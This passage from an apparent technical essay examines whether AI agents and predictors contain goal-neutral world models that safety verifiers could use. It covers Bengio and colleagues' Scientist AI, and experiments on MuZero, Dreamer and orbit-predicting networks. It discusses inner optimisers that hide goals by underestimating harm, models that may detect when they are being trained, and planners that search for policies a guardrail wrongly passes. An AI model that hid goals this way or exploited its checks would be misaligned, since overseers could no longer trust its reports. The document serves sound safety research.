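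The procedure recovered fairly accurate models on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and the theorem therefore gave no guarantee about them. The average covers all 20 candidate next states for each action, but at most five of those can occur, so the errors on those five may be several times larger than the average. Random steps also gave the agents far better coverage than a robot would get if it nearly always took route B.

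### Short-sighted agents

For goals of depth 1, the theorem gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues prove a separate result for myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve in their next step. Such an agent can be optimal without containing any information about the size of the transition probabilities, because it only has to choose the action most likely to succeed.

If someone asks a myopic robot to block the exit on its next trip and it chooses route A over route B, the developer learns that route A is at least as likely to block the exit as route B. The two probabilities could be 0.2 and 0, both 0, or both 1. The ranking therefore doesn't help a verifier check whether either route is within its limit of 0.05.

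### Randomness and hidden states

The proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and that it sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), which ARIA funded, removes both assumptions. For agents that may randomise, the result requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would succeed half the time. That is always at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, with the largest error in the 50-trip example rising from about 0.06 to about 0.10.

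Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A bet on "at most two blocked exits in ten trips" allows 56 different sequences of events, whereas each of his goals offers a choice between just two. An optimal agent prefers seven clear trips in a row (probability about 0.21) to one blocked exit (0.20), but prefers the blocked exit to eight clear trips (about 0.17). These two choices show that the risk is between 0.188 and 0.204. For agents that don't randomise, the error with such goals shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound. Agents much less general than the original theorem required must therefore contain a model.

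The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. The agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities. A robot whose camera can't see the exit could be perfect at every goal about camera images and contain no information about blocked exits. To train it on goals about the real exit, the company would again need a sensor or an inspector to score the runs.

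He also warns that penalizing an agent for taking a long time might make the result for hidden states false. His proof relies on the fact that an agent with unlimited time can reach any state by moving at random.

### States that no goal can name

Richens and colleagues say their theorem could help safety proposals that need an accurate world model, including guaranteed safe AI. Developers may be unable to model a complex environment, but if an agent is competent there, they could extract a model from it, and the model would improve as the agent did. The theorem is a precise version of Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that reliable AI planning would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

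But the theorem takes the list of states as given, and defines both the goals and the recovered model's transition probabilities over those states. If the list has only "depot" and "delivered", an agent can be optimal for every goal that can be written with them, and the recovered model will be perfectly accurate but contain no exit. Adding policies and functions likewise shrinks the set of value-equivalent models to the true one only within the states the developer started with. Competence at many goals can therefore make a model's accuracy neutral within its ontology, but it can't make the ontology complete.

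The model may also omit causes. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal without representing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Suppose crowds and blocked exits tend to occur together. The transition probabilities can describe this correctly without showing whether keeping people out of the corridor would keep the exit clear. A verifier would need this information if the building's rules changed, or if the specification referred to what would have happened otherwise.

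### Harms the agent must be able to cause

The developer can recover the risk of a blocked exit only from an agent that is competent at goals that include blocking it. A company would normally train its robot to avoid blocked exits, and might train it to refuse any goal that involves one. Such a robot would always choose the bet with fewer blocked exits, whatever the true risk. Because of this safety training, the procedure would estimate the risk at or near zero, and the verifier would pass unsafe policies.

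The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, because its proof requires the agent to return to the same starting point for each trial. It therefore doesn't cover permanent harms, such as deaths and extinctions. These include many of the harms that matter most to the designers of guaranteed safe AI.

### Getting the model to the verifier

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but this does not give a verifier a model it can use. With 20 states and five actions, there are 2,000 transition probabilities to recover, and each takes several queries. With a million states, there would be five trillion. The agent must also accept goals written in a formal language that names individual states. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

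Finding the failure rate is harder, because it requires comparing the agent's success with the best possible success, which depends on the transition probabilities that the developer is trying to learn. Richens and colleagues could calculate the rate in their experiments because they had built the environment. A developer without a trusted model can count how often the agent succeeds, but can't generally tell how much better an ideal agent would have done.

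One version of the theorem avoids this. If the agent is nearly optimal according to its own internal model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. A verifier that used the recovered model would be checking the agent against the agent's own beliefs. If the agent wrongly treats route A as safe, the recovered model will contain the same mistake, and the certificate will wrongly confirm that the route is safe. A developer could still learn a lot by comparing the recovered model with a separately built one, since any disagreement would show where to collect more data.

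### Training on many tasks and on a few

All these results assume the agent is competent at its tasks, but training on a task doesn't guarantee competence at it. The number of tasks also matters little in itself. A robot that delivers perfectly to a thousand different rooms could still have a model that is completely wrong about the exit. Adding a single family of goals about how often the exit is blocked would help the verifier more than adding another thousand rooms.

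We can assume only that a system trained on a few tasks has the information those tasks require, which may be no more than a ranking of the available actions. But a system that is competent at a very wide range of long tasks must contain fairly accurate probabilities for the common, reversible events on which those tasks depend. A goal-neutral model is therefore more plausible for general AI systems than for the delivery robot, though developers still have to test whether the training tasks covered the terms of a particular specification. Controlled experiments on transfer to new tasks provide more direct evidence of what such training retains.

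Training a model on many goals also does not make it goal-neutral, because a company could still choose between equally accurate models based on the effects of their forecasts.

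## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

In the example of the building with the caretakers, the model failed in purpose because the company kept the version that brought the highest profits. The Scientist AI is the most explicit attempt to rule out that kind of selection. Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed it in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and LawZero, the non-profit where he is scientific director, is working on it. The proposal separates predicting what will happen from choosing outputs to make something happen. A climate model, for example, gives the same forecast even if a government will respond to it foolishly.

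In a later talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals fill only an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues formalized this argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They think current training methods give AI systems goals that no designer chose. A system that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Training on people's approval then rewards answers for their effect on readers, which violates neutrality of purpose.

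### Recording claims as claims

The first step changes the training data. Most text goes in as a record that somebody made a statement, with its source and date, which leaves open whether the statement is true. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The dataset would contain the true statement that the society's FAQ included this claim in 2025. If a thousand more websites repeated the claim, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat it, while the Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people who make it. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proved statements go in as facts.

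A system trained on such records might still learn only what people tend to say. Bengio and colleagues therefore require it to consider whether each recorded claim is true, and to use that as part of the explanation for why somebody made it. A user can then ask whether the Earth accelerates upwards and get the probability that it does, instead of a prediction of what some author would write.

The paper lists requirements for this conversion step but gives no finished algorithm. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed with a plan for an early version in which existing language models would sort the text and supply a set of verified facts. Those models could introduce their own biases into the dataset. Measurements can also be hard to classify as facts or claims. If the delivery robot's exit sensor fails and keeps reporting "clear", the dataset should record only what the sensor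 reported, but somebody has to notice the problem.

### A fixed target for training

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability, Q(*y* | *x*). Its target is the Bayesian posterior

P<sub>n</sub>(*y* | *x*) = P<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*, D<sub>n</sub>),

where P<sub>0</sub> is the prior and D<sub>n</sub> is the dataset of *n* records. Training minimises an objective J that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor. The prior and the data therefore determine the right answer to every question before training starts. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer "honest" because nobody's preferences about its effects influence it. In their sense, an honest answer can be wrong, for example when the data are poor.

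Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for so many statements, so a second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might help with a question. The Predictor estimates the probability of each and averages over several sets of suggestions. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, argues that the Explainer doesn't have to be neutral, because the Predictor checks its suggestions. This check can catch false suggestions, but not missing ones. If the Explainer never suggests that a parcel trolley might block the fire exit, the Predictor may never take the possibility into account.

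### What training may not reward

Consequence-invariant training never favours a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, to the way each training step updates the Predictor, and to the choice of which saved version to keep. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

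In the caretakers' building, the company may keep the version of the predictor that best fits its past records. It must not choose a version for bringing the highest profits, or even for leading to the fewest blocked exits. The rule forbids selecting for any outcome, including good ones, and leaves safety to a separate guardrail.

The rule also forbids choosing a checkpoint by how accurate its forecasts prove after release, because a predictor can score well on that test by making its forecasts come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose. Developers must choose between checkpoints using only the fixed dataset. They may later add observations of what happened after release to a larger dataset for a new training run.

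To state the requirement formally, Bengio and colleagues consider every way of rearranging possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Let σ be one such rearrangement, and let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the rearranged question. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

J(σQ) = J(Q) and ν(σQ<sub>t</sub> | σQ<sub>t−1</sub>) = ν(Q<sub>t</sub> | Q<sub>t−1</sub>).

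Here ν is the probability that one training step turns the predictor Q<sub>t−1</sub> into Q<sub>t</sub>. If two futures were equally likely beforehand, training must treat a predictor that brings about the first the same way as its counterpart that brings about the second. The paper proves that rearranging such futures doesn't change the posterior, because the data belong to the past and the prior stays the same.

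In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward move equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between a quarter and three quarters. Any forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still steer the number. To push it towards 10, the predictor would forecast three quarters whenever the number is below 10 and one quarter whenever it is above.

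Swapping up and down gives a mirror-image future with the same prior probability. If a consequence-invariant predictor forecasts a probability of three quarters when the number is 5, it must forecast one quarter when the number is −5, so it can't push towards 10 from both 5 and −5. But it could push towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

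The requirement also applies to the training process, not to the predictor it produces. Training must treat a predictor that steers towards 10 the same as one that steers towards −10, but it could still produce either by chance. The paper concedes that the condition is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour, and it leaves to future work exactly how the formal condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

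### Forecasts that change what they predict

Consequence-invariant training prevents the company from choosing a forecast because of its effects, but it doesn't determine which forecast to publish when several would come true. In the caretakers' building, either 0.2 or 0.4 would be correct once published. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave a similar example of an election in which voters trust the AI system so much that whichever candidate it names will win.

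Bengio and colleagues solve this by putting the published forecast into the question. The Predictor doesn't answer "How likely is a blocked exit?" but "How likely is a blocked exit if the system publishes the forecast *q*?" This question has a single answer for each *q*. A forecast is consistent if

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*)),

where "do" means that somebody sets the forecast to *q* from outside, so the fact that it was published is not evidence about anything else. For the building, the answers are 0.2 if the system publishes 0.2 and 0.4 if it publishes 0.4, so both forecasts are consistent. Ordinary program code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, then chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. It would publish 0.2, and the caretakers would leave the corridor as it is.

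Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose the caretakers clear the corridor whenever the forecast is 0.1 or higher, which cuts the risk to 0.05, and otherwise do nothing, which leaves it at 0.2. Every forecast then differs from the risk that results from it. The paper suggests publishing the forecast closest to the resulting risk, which here is 0.1. This forecast is twice the resulting risk, but overestimating is the safer error, and the forecast leads the caretakers to clear the corridor.

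This method puts any preference between outcomes in a rule that people can read instead of in the Predictor's training. But the method needs correct answers to questions about forecasts that the system never publishes, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating these counterfactuals accurately as an open problem. If the company has only ever published 0.2, its records don't show what the caretakers would do after reading 0.4. The 2026 paper suggests creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, but the caretakers may behave differently from the people in those situations.

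### When the guardrail withholds an answer

The scaffold also queries the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a threshold α compared with withholding it. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

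Suppose the harmful event is a blocked fire exit, and its probability is 0.2 if the system publishes nothing and 0.4 if it publishes a forecast of 0.4. Publishing raises the log-odds by about 0.98. The guardrail would withhold the forecast with α at 0.5 but allow it with α at 1, even though the risk doubles. For a harm with a probability of one in a million, an α of 1 blocks any answer that would raise the probability above about 2.7 in a million. The threshold therefore allows much larger absolute increases for common harms than for rare ones.

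Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. They say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. An example would be withholding a warning that an exit is about to be blocked.

The Predictor checks its own answers, so a mistake that produces a bad answer may also hide the harm. Designs in which the planner and verifier share a world model have this weakness. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, treat the Predictor as one layer among several and would add partly independent checks, such as separate verifiers and limits on an agent's tools.

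### The safety bound

Training that never rewards consequences might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They use the posterior to calculate this increase.

Their argument begins with the randomly initialised networks from which training could start. It groups them into narrow bands, so that all the predictors in a band have about the same value of J and are about equally far from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. Training changes which predictors are likely within each band. Let C be the largest factor by which it multiplies the dangerous share of any band, at any point in training. The theorem then states that, at every training step,

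probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Within each band, the dangerous share is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The bound holds even if training moves all the probability into the bands with the lowest error, as it should. The theorem also assumes that training can only produce predictors that had some chance of appearing at the start.

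The difficult part is showing that C × R is small. Formally, C only has to be finite, but if R is one in a billion, a C of one billion would make the bound useless. Consequence invariance is a reason to expect a small C, because it leaves training with no direct signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, but the proof does not use it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and suggest that other researchers search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it.

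### How rare dangerous predictors might be

The case for a small R rests on harms that need many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, an AI chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical moments for each user. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, only one in 10<sup>20,000</sup> makes all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

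But mistakes in a neural network may well have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treats gradual influence as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 moments. If one predictor in a million in some band made this error, R would be at least one in a million. The paper responds that such a systematic error must be rare and that training doesn't reward its harmful effects. That is plausible, but it doesn't support a number anywhere near 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

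A geometric version of the argument treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one direction for each question. In the simplest case, a band fixes the arrow's length, and the arrow is equally likely to point anywhere. The result depends heavily on how much of the error must fall in the directions that matter for a certain harm. If 100 of a million directions matter, they account on average for one ten-thousandth of the squared error. If the harm requires them to account for a hundredth, the paper's formula puts the dangerous share below 10<sup>−7,800</sup>. If it requires only twice the average, the upper limit is about four in a billion. Nobody knows which requirement is realistic for an actual harm.

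The full formula adds terms for the number of ways the harm can happen, any unevenness in the starting networks, and how much training happens to favour dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues warn that the advantage can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect J. A mistake about a rare harm could easily be such an error, just as a missing fire exit barely affects a video simulator's average pixel error. They therefore require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight.

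In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do except by incredible luck. This makes the guarantee sound stronger than it is. Most random networks are harmless because they are incapable, but a trained Predictor has low error, so it should be compared with the extremely few random networks that happen to predict well, any of which could be capable. The paper recognises that dangerous predictors must be rare at every level of error.

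In the delivery robot example, a verifier could wrongly certify "always A" by getting only one number wrong, the 0.2 probability of a blocked exit. The argument for a small R explicitly concerns harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction, so it offers little protection against the error that matters most here.

### Hidden goals and half-trained predictors

Many AI safety researchers worry that a trained network could contain an inner optimiser, a process that pursues a goal of its own. It might answer almost all questions accurately, because accuracy helps it survive training, but underestimate harm when doing so serves its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound covers dangerous behaviour whatever its cause. To cause a difficult harm, an inner optimiser must still produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and such patterns are supposed to be rare.

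This reply leaves a problem because a single goal can coordinate thousands of errors. The harmful pattern is extremely rare among all possible patterns of answers, but networks that contain a compact goal may be much less rare among possible networks. Training may also favour these networks by accident if the planning ability that helps a network predict people also makes it more likely to plan towards a goal of its own. The factor C includes this effect. Consequence-invariant training removes any direct reward for pursuing the goal, but experiments are needed to test whether the indirect effect is small.

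The Explainer offers a second defence. It has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor's probabilities for those reasons must be consistent with each other, so a goal should be harder to hide than in a system that gives only a number. Bengio and colleagues admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it has learned internally. A network could hold information that never appears in the Explainer's statements.

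Another objection is that even if the final target is safe, stopping training early might leave a dangerous predictor. The bound covers this case because it applies at every step. Readers who doubt the assumption about C can rely on a simpler result, that the system becomes safe in the limit as the Predictor approaches the posterior. But developers always stop training at some finite point, so the simpler result gives no assurance about the predictor they deploy.

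Both results also depend on the guardrail working when it uses the posterior itself. Suppose α is 0.01 and the system releases 1,000 answers. If their effects add up, they could raise the log-odds of harm by almost 10, enough to raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2 per cent. A deployment would therefore need a limit on total risk as well as on each answer, and a proof that connects the two. Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work.

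The posterior might also favour an explanation in which a malicious agent produced the data. The paper argues that this would make the system more cautious. A posterior that favours this explanation also predicts the harm the agent would do, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

### Content and accuracy remain open

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that the predictor is neutral in purpose. A company could defeat that neutrality by following the training rules exactly but using records it chose because they lead to profitable forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that nobody has curated the data adversarially. Their analysis excludes such attacks, as well as misuse by people and unintentional, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

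The design helps with content because the Predictor can answer questions about any statement of limited length in ordinary language. It can assess "the robot blocks the fire exit" even if nobody thought of that during training, which avoids the problem of the merged state "delivered". The designers can also describe harm in words. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a mathematical formula for harm is essentially impossible where people and society are involved, and that an ambiguous description would make the Predictor less certain and the guardrail more likely to refuse. Describing harm in words gives up the formal specification and the proof that guaranteed safe AI requires.

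Even with a term for the exit, the Predictor can give a bad answer. If the data never show how the robot's route affects the exit, a prior that favours simple theories can again leave a probability of only about 0.001 on the theory that route A blocks it. The Predictor can report that figure without distortion even though the robot actually blocks the exit in one run out of five. Data from other buildings might correct the mistake, which is a good reason to train on a very broad dataset.

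The paper's definition of danger measures harm with the posterior, not the truth, so a predictor that gave this answer wouldn't count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They assume that the prior allows the true causal model and that the dataset becomes fully informative about the world as it grows. Neither assumption shows how good the answers are with the data available at a given time.

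Their claims about accuracy likewise assume enough data and computing power. They expect the Predictor to converge to the posterior on the questions that arise in use, but note that it may still be overconfident on rare ones. A planner that searches for policies the guardrail will pass can select policies whose approval depends on the Predictor's answers to those rare questions.

Bengio accepts a version of this point in the interview with 80,000 Hours, where he calls the fully adversarial case hopeless. He proposes training the planner and the guardrail together, and keeping the planner from optimising in areas where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. That should help if the Predictor accurately estimates where its own predictions are unreliable.

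### Tests and criticism so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments and lists empirical tests of the conversion step, the Predictor's caution and its use of language as future work. In September 2026, Lu and Bengio still refer to the Scientist AI's "design requirements". The experiments described on LawZero's *Research* page found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when somebody disturbs their internal activations, and often locate the disturbance perfectly. Because some training methods cause similar disturbances, models might be able to detect when they are being trained, which would make hidden goals harder to catch. These experiments don't test whether consequence-invariant training works.

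Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In one, it would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch. In the other, it would continue training an existing model with the new objective and data, to see whether the model becomes more honest without losing ability. The second approach is cheaper but lacks the mathematical guarantee, which requires a randomly initialised network. An existing model may also already have the goals that the method is meant to prevent.

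Outside criticism has mostly addressed the general idea. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an online post that predates the 2026 paper, argues that the Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as AI agents and that the method falls short for practical and theoretical reasons. Critics can now dispute two definite quantities in the bound, and they could test the post's first claim by looking for dangerous predictors among trained ones.

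Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised a different objection, that anyone could turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio agrees this is possible and plans to build such an agent himself, with the guardrail checking each action. He expects a similar guarantee to hold for this agent, but the 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor.

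## Experiments on how training objectives change world models

No experiments have yet tested the Scientist AI's training rule, but researchers have tested simpler changes of objective for years. They train world models to predict rewards, reconstruct images or predict the next observation, and then measure what each model gets right. The experiments from before 2025 are dated because they used small networks and simple games, but they are still relevant to goal neutrality because they change one part of the training at a time.

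### MuZero and unfamiliar policies

MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and action choices, but never images or physical states. The theory of value equivalence shows what such a model can leave out, and He and colleagues (2023) measured how accurate such models are in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

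To measure the learned model's error, they play a sequence of actions in the real game from a state the agent has reached and add up the rewards, counting later ones for less. They then run the same sequence in the learned model and add up the predicted rewards. The error is the absolute difference between the two sums.

For the policy that had gathered the data, the error was close to zero over the first few steps and grew with the number of steps. He and colleagues measured it up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and up to five in Breakout, the same lengths over which MuZero was trained to predict. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy whose data it was trained on.

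They then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 per state, since the game has two actions) and of four actions in the other two games. In all three games, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to grow stronger during training, possibly because the agent settled on fewer actions.

Many of those sequences are ones no sensible player would choose. He et al. therefore saved each agent's model and policy at several points in training, and used each saved model to evaluate all of that agent's saved policies. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the agent's later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards. Over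 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three games. The paper plots these errors but doesn't tabulate them, so it shows the direction of the effect without giving a figure that a verifier could use in a bound.

### How MuZero's search hides the errors

MuZero plays well in spite of these errors because of the way it plans. It simulates many possible futures in its model and, at each point, tries the action *a* with the highest value of

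*Q*(*a*) + *c* × π(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is the search's current estimate of the value of action *a*. π(*a*) is the policy prior, a network's prediction of how likely the agent is to take that action. *N* is the number of simulations from this point, *N*(*a*) is the number of those that took action *a*, and *c* is a slowly changing factor.

Suppose the delivery robot plans this way, its prior gives route B a probability of 0.99, and both routes look equally valuable. The search will first try route A when 0.01 exceeds 0.99/(1 + *N*(B)), which takes about 98 tries of route B. With equal priors, it would try route A on its second simulation. With the 0.99 prior and a budget of 50 simulations, the planner would never use the model to evaluate route A, so the model's mistakes about that route would not affect its choice.

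He and colleagues tested this explanation by giving every action the same prior and replacing MuZero's value network with random play inside the model, so that the search relied on the model alone. In Cart Pole, the search still found some useful actions but did far worse than the same search with the game's true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When they restored the prior, planning improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. They also found that, early in training in Cart Pole, the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller when the prior guided the search.

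MuZero's high scores are therefore poor evidence that its model is accurate. The agent rarely acts on the model's worst predictions, because the prior steers it towards familiar actions. But a verifier asked to check "always A" must use the model's predictions for route A, however unfamiliar that route is. The developer could keep the coverage ratio small by certifying only policies similar to the one that gathered the data, but that would rule out most new policies.

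He et al. warn that their conclusions may not apply to programs that add other training signals. They suggest that a model trained to reconstruct its observations might generalise better from limited data, because images carry more information than rewards.

### Accurate prediction and useful planning

A developer might respond by training the model on the physical state, which at least does not depend on reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues studied models of this type in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They use "objective mismatch" to mean training a model to predict accurately and then using it for something else, usually to earn reward.

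One study compared 1,000 models of Cart Pole and 2,400 of Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. It scored each model by its likelihood, meaning the probability the model gave to what actually happened in test data, and by the reward a planner earned using it. Planners tended to earn more with higher-likelihood models when the test data came from expert play, but likelihood and reward had no clear relation when the data covered the whole range of states.

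In Cart Pole, Lambert and colleagues found that models trained only on data from a reward-seeking controller quickly became worse at predicting the full range of states as training continued. A planner needs accuracy along the paths it takes, while tests on the full range of states also measure accuracy elsewhere. A model's usefulness for planning is therefore a poor way to judge whether it is suitable for a verifier.

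They contrast this with system identification, an older engineering practice. Engineers choose test inputs that cover all of a system's states and actions, collect a lot of data and fit one model for use in many tasks. A reward-seeking agent gathers data mainly on the way to its goal, because the method is meant to reduce the amount of data needed. The assumption of a goal-neutral model therefore fits system identification much better than it fits a reward-seeking agent.

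In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues started from a Cart Pole model that gave the planner a reward of 176. They searched for small changes to the network's last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The likelihood improved slightly, but the reward fell to 98 because one small error at a critical moment was enough to spoil the planner's actions.

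The researchers searched for a bad model deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. But it shows that two models can score almost the same on accuracy and lead to very different behaviour. If a company chose between such models by profit, as in the caretakers' building, its accuracy tests might not reveal it.

Lambert and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by giving more weight in training to states near the best known path. This helped the planner learn from small amounts of data but made the results more variable with larger amounts. Training only on points very close to that path hurt performance, because the controller sometimes strayed from it. The method requires knowing the best path in advance, which makes it impractical for a new task.

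This repair is counterproductive for a verifier because it makes the model more accurate where a good policy goes and less accurate where a bad policy might go. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the solutions proposed since and still considered the best way to learn a model an open question. A safety check also has to cover changes in the environment, and *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) more recently concluded that the mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

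### Removing the reward signal from Dreamer

Dreamer is a program that learns a world model and then practises inside it. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) applied its third version to more than 150 tasks with the same settings. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent state. Other parts of the program use that state to predict the reward, predict whether the episode will continue, and reconstruct the observation. Training normally adjusts the encoder to reduce the errors in all three, so both images and rewards affect what information the latent state keeps.

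Hafner and colleagues removed one of these influences on the latent states at a time, testing Dreamer on 14 tasks. In one version, the reward and value predictions no longer shaped the latent states, although Dreamer still learned to predict rewards from those states. In another, reconstructing observations no longer shaped them. Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction. This is the most direct evidence that a system can learn a useful model largely without reward determining what the model represents.

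An experiment with the second version of Dreamer on 55 Atari games gives a sense of how large the effect is. The table below shows two of the several score measures reported in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). In the middle column, 1 is a professional player's score. In the last column, 1 is the human world record, and each game's score is capped at 1.

| What shaped the latent states | Median score against a professional | Mean score against the record, capped |
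|---|---|---|
| Images and rewards | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| Images but not rewards | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| Rewards but not images | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Removing the influence of images lowered the score in 51 of the games and raised it in three. Removing the influence of rewards raised the score in some games, which may mean that representations not tied to past rewards cope better with new situations. But removing it also lowered the uncapped mean score relative to a professional player from 11.33 to 6.18, though a handful of games dominate that figure.

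Reward still affected these models through their data, because Dreamer gathers its own experience while trying to earn reward. In *Minecraft*, the third version received rewards for 12 items that lead up to finding a diamond, so its experience will come disproportionately from the places where it looks for those items. The ablation therefore addresses neutrality in content but not in accuracy. To address accuracy, the developer would also need to change how the agent explores.

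The experiment also measures success by the reward Dreamer earns. A high score shows that the latent state contains what the task needs, but not that it contains anything else. If Dreamer delivered parcels equally well without the reward's influence, the company would still have to test whether the latent state distinguished a blocked exit from a clear one.

A model trained by reconstruction can also miss small but important details. The second version of Dreamer did badly at *Video Pinball*, and *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* suggests that this is because the ball occupies a single pixel. A model can reconstruct nearly the whole picture and still omit the ball, just as it could omit the fire exit that fills one pixel in a thousand in the earlier example. Dreamer's poor play drew attention to the problem because the ball affects the score, but omitting the fire exit would not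 change the delivery robot's score.

Another part of Dreamer's training pushes the latent states to be easy to predict. Hafner and colleagues explain that earlier world models needed this pressure to be strong for complex scenes, which contain many details that don't matter for control, and weak for simple graphics in which single pixels matter. If a developer chose the strength based on task scores, the task would still influence the model. The third version prevents this by using one setting for all tasks, but the remaining pressure may discourage the model from representing rare hazards if they are hard to predict.

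### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A developer can remove reward from the data as well, by training a model only to predict what comes next in a fixed set of records. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether such a model learns the laws that produced its data. Their main example comes from astronomy, where Kepler could predict the planets' positions and Newton later explained their motion by forces that also apply to tides and falling objects.

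Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict them very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, though a few examples should have been enough if it had organised what it learned around masses, distances and forces. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they didn't recover Newton's law, and they got different formulas for different sets of solar systems.

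The network seems to have learned rules of thumb that work for the prediction task. Many internal descriptions can produce the same forecast of a planet's next position, and the training objective doesn't favor the one physicists use. The network was trained without reward, so leaving reward out of training can't be enough to give a model the intended ontology.

Vafa and colleagues found a related effect in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict legal moves tended to treat different positions as alike if the same next moves were legal in both. This closely resembles the robot's merged state "delivered". In principle, the network must distinguish such positions to predict a whole game, because they lead to different moves later, but it may get most of its training score without doing so.

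If an engineer attaches a detector to such a network to read off the force on a cable, the detector may be right only for the kinds of motion it was trained on. A certificate that relies on the detector would then be subject to the detector's errors in new situations.

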